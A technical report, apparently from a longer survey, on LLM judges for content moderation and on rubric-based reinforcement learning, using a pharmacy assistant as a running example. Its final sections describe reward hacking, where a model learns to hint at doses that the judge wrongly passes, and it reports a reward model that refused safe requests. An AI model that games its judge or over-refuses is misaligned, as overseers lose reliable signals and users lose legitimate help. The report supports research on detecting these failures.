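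Lu and colleagues tested CaseLaw on 50,000 posts about relations between men and women. Twenty moderators had labelled each post as safe or as low, medium or high risk. The revised policy added exemptions for feelings without hostility (such as missing a former partner), constructive views, legal or safety education, and factual discussion of one individual. These exemptions changed the labels of 10,000 posts.

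The library held 40,000 of the posts, and 5,000 others formed the test set. The table gives average precision and recall across the four risk levels, as percentages. The last column is an estimate that does not appear in the paper.

| Judge | Precision / recall before | Precision / recall after | Estimated accuracy on relabelled posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model with the policy in its prompt | 49.8 / 49.8 | 45.9 / 46.1 | 30% |
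| Llama Guard | 58.8 / 58.8 | 50.3 / 50.1 | 15% |
| General model with retrieved examples, never relabelled | 64.9 / 64.9 | 54.1 / 53.8 | 10% |
| Fine-tuned model | 77.2 / 76.6 | 65.1 / 65.6 | 20% |
| Class-RAG | 79.5 / 78.6 | 66.0 / 66.1 | 15% |
| CaseLaw | 84.6 / 83.9 | 82.9 / 82.8 | 80% |

The estimate treats average recall as accuracy and assumes that each judge did equally well on the unchanged posts before and after the revision. Of CaseLaw's 82.8 points after the revision, the unchanged posts contribute 67.1 (80% of 83.9). The remaining 15.7 must come from the relabelled fifth, so CaseLaw judged roughly 80% of those posts correctly.

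CaseLaw clearly adapted, but the comparison with the other judges is unfair. Its library received the new labels, while the judge with retrieved examples was deliberately left with the old ones. Llama Guard had no access to the revision either, so 10% to 15% is roughly what a judge gets by chance when it still applies its old standard.

Class-RAG, a trained classifier that also takes the policy and retrieved examples as input, is in the same range. Lu and colleagues describe its example library as editable but do not report editing it. The estimate suggests that they didn't, or that Class-RAG's training outweighed the new labels. They also don't report retraining the fine-tuned model. If retraining on the new labels restored that model's original accuracy, CaseLaw would lead it by about 6 points instead of 17.

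The model with the policy in its prompt is the closest here to a rubric-conditioned judge. It was weak before the revision and only slightly weaker after it, so most of its poor performance was unrelated to transfer. Its prompt may never have included the revision, because the appendix describes the exemption rules as "used only to construct the policy-change evaluation setting". The experiment therefore can't show that relabelling cases works better than editing text. Showing that would require a stronger model with the four exemptions written into its prompt.

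### What the relabelling costs

If the changes were spread evenly, about 8,000 of the 40,000 library cases needed new labels. Relabeling them at 30 seconds each would take a moderator about 67 hours, whereas writing four exemptions into a prompt might take an afternoon. About 1,000 of the 5,000 posts used to set the thresholds would also need new labels.

Moderators also have to find the affected cases. Lu and colleagues suggest searching by keyword and by similarity to a few typical posts, then checking each result by hand. If half of the results were unaffected, the checking time would double. The experiment doesn't measure what this search would miss, because the moderators had already labelled every post under both policies.

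A smaller library takes less work to relabel but gives less accurate results. Macro F1 was 83.8 with 40,000 cases, 78.4 with 20,000 and 64.0 with 1,000. Accuracy also depends on the balance of labels. When the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest, macro F1 fell to 69.3 and recall on the worst label fell to 51.4%. Relaxing the rules moves cases towards "safe", so it can unbalance a balanced library. The pharmacy has only 200 graded transcripts, nine in ten of them compliant, so it would do better to edit its rubric and regrade a handful of examples.

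### Training a judge to depend on the policy text

Editing a policy or rubric changes a judge's verdicts only if the judge follows the text. Llama Guard often missed posts that Bluesky's policy expressly covered, and a small judge in the reversed-rubric test usually kept its old verdict. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) tried to train a 9-billion-parameter model to follow the written policy.

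The researchers gave the model the same texts under many conflicting policies. For each of seven kinds of harm, such as hate speech or drug sales, they wrote a moderate policy and four stricter or looser versions. For some kinds of harm, they also made three to five small variants of each version, for example by removing one protected group, which gave 15 to 25 policies per kind. Suppose an insult breaks 12 of 20 policies. A model that reads the policy can be right every time, but one that ignores it will give the same answer under all 20 and so can be right at most 60% of the time.

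The method needs policies that leave little room for interpretation. Chakrabarti and colleagues had a language model reword each policy, then had SafetyKit, a moderation tool built on GPT-4, label the same texts under both wordings. People reviewed the texts whose labels differed and clarified the policy until the two sets of labels matched at an F1 above 0.9. The pharmacy's original clause would probably have failed this test on the case of the parent of the 30 kg child.

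The test used texts and policy variants that the model had not seen in training. The table gives F1 as a percentage. Ethos is an outside collection of hate speech.

| Test | CoPE | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91 | 87 | 73 |
| Toxic speech | 90 | 75 | 49 |
| Sexual content | 89 | 82 | 64 |
| Self-harm | 88 | 88 | 70 |
| Harassment | 73 | 30 | 50 |
| Ethos | 84 | 84 | 74 |

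This is good evidence that a small judge can follow a revised policy on a familiar subject. It is weaker evidence about new subjects, because the unseen policies covered the same kinds of harm as the training policies and often differed from them by only a clause. CoPE had also learned from labels made in the same way as the test labels, which gave it an advantage over GPT-4o.

Two models with fixed lists of harms, LlamaGuard3-8B and ShieldGemma-9B, scored 83 and 82 on Ethos, so a judge evidently doesn't need to read the policy to do well on it. This weakens the case for taking the Ethos result as a sign of strong generalization to unseen policies, as Chakrabarti and colleagues do.

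*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a benchmark for judging images, has a better way to score transfer to a changed policy. It pairs two policies that require different verdicts on the same image and counts the pair as correct only if the judge gets both right. A judge that ignores the policy gets one verdict right in every pair, so its accuracy is 50% but its pair score is 0.

*LPG* (2026) describes another check, in which the tester deletes only the rule that a text breaks, so the verdict should become "safe". With Qwen3-4B, a small general model, the verdict became "safe" for 64% of unsafe texts, and for 82% when the model reasoned first. With DynaGuard-8B, a specialist model trained to apply supplied policies, the figure was only 36%. The pharmacy could run this check by deleting its second question, but it should count only replies that the judge flagged before the deletion, because otherwise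 a judge that passes everything would get a perfect score.

Training on policies may also help only with similar policies. In *UniGuard* (2026), adding policies from one benchmark to the training data of a very small judge raised its score on that benchmark's test set from 64.78 to 70.26 but barely changed its scores on two other benchmarks.

### Applying several rules at once

OpenAI trained two open models, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, to reason from whatever policy a developer supplies, so developers can switch to a new policy without retraining them. For example, in March 2026 OpenAI released policies on content for teenagers as prompts for these models.

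OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports an internal test in which models received several policies at once, and an answer was counted as correct only if the verdict on every policy was right. The larger safeguard model was correct on 46.3% of inputs, the smaller on 43.6%, and GPT-5-thinking on 43.2%. Without the extra training, the same two safeguard models scored about 32%.

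Accuracy on each individual policy is higher than these figures, which count an input as correct only if the model gets every policy right. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies came with each input. If there were five and errors were independent, 46.3% would mean about 86% accuracy on each policy. With ten, it would mean about 93%. The training helped much less on two public collections, where it raised the larger model's F1 by 2.5 and 2.6 points.

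*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test with 1,000 conversations, each paired with three policies. The simplest policy had about 16 independent rules. The second added exceptions and conditional requirements, for about 29 rules, and the third expressed a similar structure in invented terms. Language models wrote the policies and voted on the labels. Experts reviewed a sample and agreed with over 90% of the labels in it. The judge had to name every rule the conversation broke and no others. The table shows the percentage of perfect answers.

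| Judge | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | With invented terms too |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| GPT-5.5, one rule per call | 47.8 | 51.5 | 12.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule per call | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that exceptions and conditions make the task substantially harder. But the number of rules may explain GPT-5.5's whole drop from 54.0% to 35.3%, because both figures correspond to about 96% accuracy on each rule if errors are independent. By the same calculation, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b's accuracy on each rule does fall, from about 94% to 87%.

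This matters for policy revisions because they are often exceptions, as at Xiaohongshu. The smaller judge recovered most of its accuracy when it received one rule at a time, but Zhang and colleagues had already organized the relevant parts of the policy for each call. A developer would have to do the same, including each new exception alongside the rule it qualifies in that rule's call.

A common error was applying an exception because one phrase seemed to fit. Suppose the pharmacy lets its assistant restate a dose that the user's own doctor prescribed. A judge might then pass any reply to a user who mentions a doctor. The pharmacists should therefore add test transcripts in which the exception seems to apply but doesn't.

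More reasoning helped GPT-5.5 most on the policies with invented terms, and hardly at all on independent rules. Stronger models have since replaced GPT-5.5, so current judges may do better on all three levels.

However, reading the policy is not always the most accurate method. OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. The pharmacy fits all three cases for which *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the models: the subject is nuanced, the developer has too few samples to train a classifier for each risk, and speed matters less than a good explanation.

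### Moving to a new domain

Judges trained on graded examples often do badly on new questions, as the chemistry grader described earlier did. Essay scorers have the same problem, according to *Activations as Features* (2025). Do, Park and colleagues (*Towards Prompt Generalization*, 2025) reduced it by also giving their scorer a grammar-corrected version of each essay. Grammar mistakes look much the same whatever the question, so what the scorer learns about them carries over to new questions.

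Liu, Lu and Qi reported in 2025 that models trained on 3,192 English-test essays reached a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.81. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) points out that the test essays answered the same eight questions as the training essays, so the result doesn't show how well the models would grade answers to new questions. To find out whether its judge will work at the veterinary branch, the pharmacy needs graded transcripts from that branch.

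In *When Rubrics Change*, Kumar, Wittawatolarn and colleagues (2026) compared the two formats more directly. They used 500 school essays that people had graded from 0 to 4 on six rubrics, such as the use of counterarguments. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on four of the rubrics and tested it on the other two, rotating the rubrics until each had been used for testing. The model always received the text of the rubric it was applying.

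| Judge | Exact matches | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, rubric text only | 37.2% | 0.222 |
| Llama, trained on other rubrics and other essays | 39.9% | 0.353 |
| Llama, trained on other rubrics, including grades for the test essays | 47.0% | 0.431 |
| GPT-5-mini, rubric text only | 49.2% | 0.410 |
| GPT-5, rubric text only | 53.2% | 0.450 |

Training on other rubrics raised macro F1 a lot but exact matches only slightly. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to the untrained model giving nearly every essay one of a few common grades. So the training seems to have taught the model how graders use the scale more than how to apply an unfamiliar criterion. Such training would help less with yes/no verdicts, because there is no scale to learn.

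GPT-5 did better without any graded essays. For a developer with a new policy and few grades, a stronger model and a clear rubric look like a better first step than training a small judge. None of these judges is good enough to use unsupervised, though, and the test set had only about 100 essays.

A judge trained on a wide range of written standards may transfer better. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model, a judge whose scores guide the training of another model. They wrote 200 principles, such as preferring clear and concise language without jargon, and trained the model on 150 of them. They then tested how well it ranked answers by their adherence to each of the other 50. It put 81.9% of pairs in the right order, compared with 71.3% for the same model before training and 82.5% for GPT-4.1. Three reward models with fixed preferences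 scored between 63.0% and 71.4%.

When Yu and colleagues removed the principles from both training and testing, accuracy was still 67.4%, so the written principles added about 15 points. Many answers were evidently better or worse under almost any principle.

The training method also mattered. Rewarding the judge for rankings close to the reference worked well, but training it to copy the reference answers lowered its accuracy to 62.3%, below that of the untrained model. Yu and colleagues suggest that copying led the judge to memorize. A developer who trains a judge to read policies should check that it is still more accurate than the untrained model on policies it hasn't seen.

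These principles differ considerably from a company policy. They concern general qualities such as tone and structure, and the unseen principles came from the same five categories as the training ones. Four language models, including GPT-4.1, produced the reference rankings for both training and testing. Two people checked each test ranking and kept only those they both accepted. This removes bad rankings, but the rest can still reflect the models' preferences.

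### Replacing the judging model

Replacing the judging model doesn't change the policy, so all the human verdicts stay valid. The rubric and the graded examples can be reused too, but they may not work as well with the new model. In Peng and colleagues' study, for example, requiring strict and complete evidence made one judge more accurate and another less accurate. Rubrics written by a language model are a particular risk, since other models sometimes disagreed widely when applying them.

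Retrieval adds settings that are specific to one model. If the model that measures similarity changes, the program has to process every stored case again, and the old thresholds no longer represent the same degree of similarity. Changing the model that describes the posts can also make results worse. When Lu and colleagues replaced that model, NoteCap, with each of three large general models and kept the library and thresholds fixed, precision on safe posts fell from 85.3% to between 75.5% and 80.0%. The test overstates NoteCap's advantage because the thresholds had been set on the same 5,000 posts, but it also shows how closely such thresholds can depend on one model.

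The pharmacy's statistical correction also needs new estimates of recall and specificity, because the existing ones were measured on the old judge. The pharmacy can get them by running the new judge on the 200 graded transcripts, without any new grading. To find out which judge is more accurate, it can compare the old and new judges in the same way as the two formats, with the pharmacists grading only the transcripts on which the judges disagree.

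## Using the judge as a reward in training

So far the pharmacy has used its judge only to check replies the assistant has already written, but it could also use the verdicts to train the assistant to break the policy less often. This is called rubric-based reinforcement learning. A program turns the judge's verdicts on rubric criteria into a reward, and training makes responses that earn high rewards more likely.

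Training demands more of a judge than evaluation does. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a wrong verdict in an evaluation only adds noise, but a systematic error by the judge during training becomes an incentive for the model.

### From verdicts to a reward

Most of the methods below use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. (The "policy" in this name is the field's word for the model being trained, not a set of written rules.) For each question, training goes through five steps:

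1. The trained model writes several responses to the same question, often 8 or 16.
2. The judge decides whether each response meets each criterion.
3. A program computes each response's reward, which is the share of the total weight that its criteria earned.
4. The program compares each reward with the group's average.
5. An update makes the responses above the average more likely and those below it less likely.

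Let $w_k$ be the weight of criterion $k$, and let $v_{ik}$ be 1 if response $i$ meets that criterion and 0 if it doesn't. With positive weights, the reward is

$$r_i = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, v_{ik}}{\sum_k w_k}$$

The comparison with the group produces a number called the advantage. If the $n$ rewards have the average $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}(r_j - \mu)^2$$

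For the update, let $\rho_{i,t}$ be the new probability of the $t$-th token in response $i$, divided by its probability when the model wrote the response. Training maximizes the average over all tokens of

$$\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

The clip function keeps the ratio within its two limits. If the advantage is positive, raising a token's probability increases this quantity only up to the limit, so one lucky response can't change the model too much. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) sets the limits at 20% below 1 and 28% above it. It also subtracts a penalty for drifting from the original model, which Yu and colleagues left out.

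Suppose a parent asks the pharmacy's assistant how much liquid painkiller to give a child of 30 kg, and pointing to one row of the label's table still counts as a violation. The rubric has four criteria:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| 1. The reply does not pick out a dose for a particular person. | 5 |
| 2. It quotes the label's whole dosing table. | 2 |
| 3. It offers to put the parent in touch with a pharmacist. | 2 |
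| 4. It is polite. | 1 |

The assistant writes four replies, all of them polite:

| Reply | Criteria met | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Quotes the table and offers a pharmacist | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.0 | 1.30 |
| B. Quotes the table | 1, 2, 4 | 0.8 | 0.56 |
| C. Quotes the table, points to the 30 kg row and offers a pharmacist | 2, 3, 4 | 0.5 | −0.56 |
| D. Quotes the table and points to the 30 kg row | 2, 4 | 0.3 | −1.30 |

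The average reward is 0.65 and the standard deviation is 0.269, so reply A's advantage is 0.35 / 0.269, or 1.30. The update makes A and B more likely and C and D less likely.

Judging is the main expense. According to *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), a rubric that is written once and stored requires one yes/no call per criterion for each reply. With four criteria and eight replies per question, the pharmacy would need 32 calls for each question.

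GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. Reply C scores badly because of the sentence about the 30 kg row, but the update also makes its offer of a pharmacist less likely. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this problem on 1,000 solutions to maths problems. In solutions with a right answer, 18.2% of the steps were wrong, and in solutions with a wrong answer, 49.9% of the steps were right. They applied the reward from each criterion only to the step it judged. Compared with a single rubric score for the whole solution, this raised average accuracy by 3.57 points for one model and 2.75 for a larger one. The problem is probably smaller for short customer replies. It also partly averages out, since training on reply A makes the offer of a pharmacist more likely.

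### Making compliance a condition for any reward

Reply C breaks the policy but gets a reward of 0.5, half the maximum. A curt refusal that quotes and offers nothing would get the same reward because it would meet only criterion 1. Raising the weight of criterion 1 from 5 to 6 would give the refusal a higher reward than Reply C, but changing the weights would not fix a second, worse problem.

GRPO compares replies only within a group. Suppose all four replies point to the 30 kg row, three of them like D and one like C. Their rewards are 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5, and C's advantage is +1.73. Training would then make C's violation more likely because the reply also offered a pharmacist.

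The remedy is to make compliance a condition for any reward. Let $g_i$ be 1 if the reply complies with the policy and 0 if it doesn't:

$$r_i = g_i\,\frac{\sum_k w_k\, v_{ik}}{\sum_k w_k}$$

In the original group, the rewards become 1.0, 0.8, 0 and 0, with advantages of about 1.21, 0.77, −0.99 and −0.99. In the group where every reply is a violation, all the rewards are 0, so the model learns nothing from it.

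Yu and colleagues at Huawei used a gate of this kind to train a model that answers questions about images. A response got no reward if it failed any essential criterion or only partly met two or more of them. Across 15 benchmarks, the model's average score was 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than with a reward for the final answer alone. Yu and colleagues also changed several other things, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the gate.

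In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) put hard rules first by setting the reward to the number of hard rules a response meets, plus a fraction below 1 for its quality on graded principles. Meeting one more hard rule therefore always outweighs any gain in quality. But if every response in a group breaks the same rule, quality still decides which ones get a positive advantage, and dividing by the group's standard deviation can turn a tiny difference into a large one. To avoid rewarding violations, the developer has to give all the responses in that group the same reward.

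Because of the gate, the model learns nothing from a group with no compliant reply. If each of $G$ replies complies with probability $p$, the chance of such a group is $(1-p)^G$. With eight replies, this is negligible when $p$ is 90% but 43% when $p$ is 10%, so the gate wastes the most groups on the questions where the assistant most needs training. Sampling 16 replies would lower the 43% to 19% but take twice as much compute.

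Bansal and colleagues at the investment company Vanguard studied this problem in a model that rewrites search queries. With an all-or-nothing reward, rewards differed within only 6.5% of groups. With a reward that combined several graded components, they differed within 44%. More than half the groups therefore still had identical rewards, although the researchers argue that a graded reward almost always differs between responses. The pharmacy's gated reward is partly graded, since compliant replies can still differ on the other three criteria.

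With a gate, the judge's errors on the compliance criterion also have a larger effect on the reward. At the error rates measured earlier, three in ten violations would pass the pharmacy's gate and could earn a high reward, while about one in 18 good replies would earn nothing.

The pharmacy can give some of this work to a program instead of the judge. For criteria that a program can check, Yu and colleagues used a language model only to extract the relevant value from the response, then had a program compare it with the right answer. The pharmacy could check this way whether a dose is on the label, but not whether a reply chooses a dose for a particular person. Yu and colleagues also trained their judge on verdicts from several stronger models, which raised its accuracy on individual criteria from 71.7% to 95.0%.

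### Rubrics as Rewards

*Rubrics as Rewards* (July 2025) tested whether judging with a rubric works better than having the judge score each response from 1 to 10 without one. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, class its method among those that use a separate rubric for each question.

The experiment used about 20,000 medical questions and about 20,600 science questions. A language model read each question and a reference answer, then wrote the criteria, 7.5 per question on average. It labelled each criterion essential (weight 5), important (3 or 4), optional (1 or 2) or a pitfall (−1 or −2).

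The researchers combined the criteria in two ways. In the explicit version, the judge gives a verdict on each criterion and a program adds up the weights, as in the pharmacy example. In the implicit version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one score from 1 to 10. This takes only one call per response but leaves the weighting of the criteria to the judge, so a developer who wants a compliance gate would have to judge compliance separately.

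The trained model was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that is now outdated. The better of the two versions beat the plain score by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. These are relative gains, so a rise from 30% to 39.3% would count as 31%. HealthBench grades answers with rubrics, which may favour a model trained on rubrics. The gain was much smaller on GPQA-Diamond, which doesn't use rubrics.

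The rubric had a smaller advantage over a judge that scored each response against a reference answer. The rubric matched or exceeded that judge, which is unsurprising because the rubrics were based on the same reference answers. When a model wrote rubrics without seeing the reference answers, the trained model's HealthBench score fell from 35.9% to 32.4%.

The benefit also depended on the judge. The table shows the model's scores on medical questions, as percentages, after training with the implicit version of the rubric reward.

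| Judge | Plain score | Score with rubric |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.3 | 27.9 |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 25.4 | 26.2 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 24.9 | 25.0 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 22.0 | 26.7 |

The rubric helped the smallest judge most and made almost no difference to the 14-billion-parameter judge. The finer details of the rubric mattered little. Leaving out the pitfalls didn't change the HealthBench score, and leaving out the importance labels raised it slightly, from 37.2% to 38.8%. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score from 37.2% to 34.9%.

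### Training with a judge that disagrees with experts

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write research plans and had experts check the results. A language model extracted a research goal and a list of criteria from each of 6,872 machine learning papers, and a second model cut each list to ten criteria.

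The judge was a copy of the model from before training. It also saw the rubric and a reference plan, which made grading a plan easier than writing one. A criterion counted as met only if the relevant part of the plan also followed seven general guidelines, such as being specific and having no overlooked flaws. The reward was the share of criteria met, minus a penalty for plans over 750 words. Without the penalty, plans grew much longer during training, since a longer plan is likely to cover more criteria.

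Twenty-five experts then compared plans the model wrote for 100 research goals before and after training. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons, and in 77% when asked which plan better addressed the requirements. But they preferred it in only 44% for clarity and 36% for feasibility. One of the seven guidelines required plans not to waste money or effort, and the training judge applied it poorly.

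Goel and colleagues also compared the experts' verdicts on individual criteria with those of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The judges agreed with 89% to 98% of the experts' verdicts that a plan failed a criterion, but with only 22% to 49% of their verdicts that a plan met one. The experts usually counted a criterion as met even if the plan addressed it imperfectly, so much of the gap probably comes from how the experts and the models treated partial success.

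These three strict judges evaluated the finished plans but were not used in training. Small models that can run on a developer's own machines tend to be too lenient, so Goel and colleagues told the training judge to list a plan's weaknesses before giving its verdicts.

Strictness does less harm in a reward than in a compliance check. Suppose a judge accepts a share $a$ of the criteria that experts consider met and a share $b$ of those they consider unmet. If the experts consider a share $q$ of a plan's criteria met, the judge's average reward for that plan is

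$$b + (a - b)\,q$$

The slope $a - b$ is Youden's J again. On the trained model's plans, Claude Sonnet 4 had $a = 0.34$ and $b = 0.04$, so J was 0.30. A plan that the experts consider perfect would score 0.34 on average, and a worthless one 0.04. The better plan still scores higher, and GRPO compensates for the narrow range by dividing by the standard deviation.

But a small J makes the reward very noisy. Suppose the experts consider eight of ten criteria met in one plan and seven in another. If its errors are independent, the judge would favour the better plan only about 56% of the time, counting ties as half. Training can still work because it makes many thousands of such comparisons. Errors would matter much more if the judge were used as a gate, because a judge that accepted only 34% of compliant replies would give no reward to the other two-thirds.

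Goel and colleagues also trained a smaller model to imitate the reference plans. Its score on the rubrics fell from 12.0% to 3.4%, while training with rubric rewards raised it to 29.7%. The reference plans were vague summaries that scored only 24.1%, so this isn't a fair test of learning from examples in general.

### Reward models trained on human comparisons

The older way to get a reward uses examples that people have judged and needs no rubric. People see two responses to the same question and choose the better one, and a reward model learns to give a higher score to the response they chose. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers response $y^+$ to response $y^-$ on question $x$ is

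$$P(y^+ \succ y^-) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,\,y^+)\; -\; r(x,\,y^-))}}$$

If two responses score 3 and 1, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is 0.88. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. This produces an example-calibrated judge whose examples are comparisons instead of verdicts.

The formula uses only the difference between the scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that adding the same amount to both scores therefore changes nothing, so the scores aren't absolute measurements. This is harmless in GRPO, which subtracts the group's average anyway, but it means no particular score marks the line between compliance and violation. The pharmacy could use a reward model to judge which compliant reply is more helpful, but would need something else for the gate.

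*Open Rubric System* (2026) adds that a single learned score doesn't show which consideration decided a judgement, which makes mistakes hard to trace. It still calls reward models that produce such scores strong practical baselines.

### OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) has the most direct comparison of the two kinds of reward among the studies cited here. Its models are long out of date, but it is still useful because the researchers tested compliance with a written policy. They trained an OpenAI chatbot to follow a policy on which requests to refuse and in what style. For example, a refusal should include a short apology and should not criticize the user.

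They split the policy into yes/no propositions, such as "Response contains a short apology". A judge estimated the probability that each proposition was true, and a program added the results to the score from an ordinary reward model:

$$R = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

Here $R_{\text{helpful}}$ comes from a reward model trained on human comparisons of helpfulness that include no unsafe requests. Each $\phi_i$ is the probability that a proposition, or a combination of propositions such as an ideal refusal, is true.

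The method uses both rules and examples. The judge's prompts contained descriptions of the policy and a few examples, and the researchers adjusted these prompts by hand until the judge did well on 518 responses that they had labelled themselves. The weights $w_i$ came from a separate set of about 6,700 conversations, each with four responses written by a model to be good or bad in specified ways. The rules determined which response should rank higher. If response $a$ should rank above response $b$, the fitting procedure minimizes

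$$\max\big(0,\ 1 + R(b) - R(a)\big)$$

This is 0 once $a$ leads by at least 1 point.

For comparison, Mu and colleagues asked trained annotators to rate four responses to each safety prompt from 1 to 7, and added these ratings to the reward model's training data. Researchers then evaluated the resulting models' responses without knowing which model had written each one. The table gives percentages, and F1 combines the two columns before it.

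| Reward | No disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons only | 93.6 | 98.1 | 95.8 |
| With human safety ratings | 100.0 | 84.7 | 91.7 |
| With written rules | 97.3 | 97.0 | 97.1 |

Mu and colleagues present the written rules as the better method because they led to a higher F1, which weights the two errors equally. But on 790 unsafe requests from real users, the model trained on human ratings produced disallowed content in 0.2% to 1.2% of its responses, depending on which tool checked them, compared with 4.0% to 4.8% for the model trained with written rules. A cautious pharmacy might therefore choose the human ratings. The rules also beat helpfulness comparisons alone by only 1.3 F1 points, which is within the margin of error.

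The unnecessary refusals came from an imbalance in the examples. The first model trained on the human ratings refused every safe request in the test. Only a third of the safe prompts came with a badly rated refusal, so the reward model was trained on three times as many good refusals as bad ones. These ratings made up 1% of its training data. The table shows the results after Mu and colleagues added more bad refusals and trained again. A reward built from rules avoids this problem because it penalizes every unnecessary refusal.

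Written rules also helped correct for outdated examples. Mu and colleagues had another reward model, trained on old safety data, that led to too many refusals. Adding the rules to this reward model raised F1 from 87.7 to 94.2 in a smaller version of the chatbot. The pharmacy could also add rules after a policy change, when its old comparisons are still useful for tone and clarity but wrong about dosing tables.

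Fitted weights gave an F1 of 94.1, only slightly higher than the 92.9 and 93.1 from two sets of hand-chosen weights. Fitting mattered more for style. The smaller chatbot refused in the right style 77% of the time with fitted weights, but 68% and 3% with the two hand-chosen sets.

### Using human judgements to build a rubric reward

More recent methods often use graded examples to write or test the rubric, then use the rubric as the reward. Bansal and colleagues did this with about 100 examples. Experts graded rewritten search queries by whether the resulting documents answered the user's question, and explained why some rewrites worked better than others. The researchers turned these explanations into four weighted criteria and checked that the judge's scores matched the experts' grades before training.

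The trained model found up to 6% more of the right documents than one trained with an all-or-nothing reward. But the reward also included an automatic measure of search quality, so the rubric may not account for all of the improvement. The check before training used the same queries that had produced the explanations, so a pharmacy that copies the procedure should set aside fresh transcripts for this check.

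*RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) uses human preferences to train the judge. The judge learns to give higher rubric scores to the responses that people preferred, and then supplies the reward for training another model.

Liu and Wang rely less on human preferences, using them only to choose which rubrics to keep. A large model wrote each rubric from the instruction alone, so the preferences couldn't influence its wording. The model then scored two responses separately, without knowing which one was preferred. Liu and Wang kept the 30,310 of 41,388 cases where the scores agreed with the recorded preference, and trained a small rubric writer and a small judge on them.

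When Liu and Wang also rewarded the rubric writer for rubrics that picked out the preferred response, it predicted preferences better, but its rubrics became less like those that experts wrote. They also tested rival judges that compared responses in pairs. Training with the one that predicted preferences most accurately made a model worse at following instructions than it had been before. A judge's accuracy on existing examples therefore does not reliably predict what a model will learn from it. The pharmacists should grade a fresh sample of a newly trained assistant's replies before the pharmacy puts it into service.

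## How training exploits a judge, and how to detect it

A judge that is accurate on the assistant's current replies may become less accurate once its verdicts are used as a reward, because training changes the replies. Training makes high-scoring replies more common, including those that score highly only because of the judge's errors. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for a rise in reward without a matching improvement in quality.

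### How rare mistakes become common

Suppose parents ask the pharmacy's assistant for a child's dose. In 60% of replies the assistant follows the policy, and in 38% it openly recommends a dose. In the other 2% it hints at one, for example by saying that parents of a child this size usually look at the fourth row. The judge passes these hints, which the pharmacists count as violations, but agrees with them on the other 98% of replies. Say the judge's average reward is 0.8 for compliant replies, 0 for open violations, and 1.0 for hints, which score highest because they also answer the parent's question.

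Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use an idealized form of training that raises the reward while limiting how far the model drifts from its original behaviour. It changes the probability of each response $y$ according to

$$p_{\text{new}}(y) \propto p_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{\lambda r(y)}$$

Here $r(y)$ is the reward and $\lambda$ is the strength of the training. Applied to the pharmacy's three kinds of reply, the formula gives:

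| Strength λ | Average reward | Replies that comply | Replies that hint at a dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 60% | 2% |
| 5 | 0.81 | 91% | 8% |
| 10 | 0.84 | 80% | 20% |
| 20 | 0.93 | 35% | 65% |

A little training helps because it removes the open violations. More training replaces good replies with hints, while the average reward keeps rising. By the last row, the judge agrees with the pharmacists on only 35% of replies, although the judge hasn't changed.

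Judges with similar accuracy on ordinary outputs can perform very differently when used in training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared two judges' grades with those of medical experts on answers by GPT-4 models. GPT-4o-mini reached a macro F1 of 76.3% and gpt-oss-120b reached 80.2%. When each judge supplied the reward for training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as gpt-oss-120b did.

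### Crediting criteria that a response does not meet

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, once with each judge. A panel of three stronger judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) applied the same rubrics to the same responses, so any difference in score had to come from the judges. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the last check and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel judges rejected.

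| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
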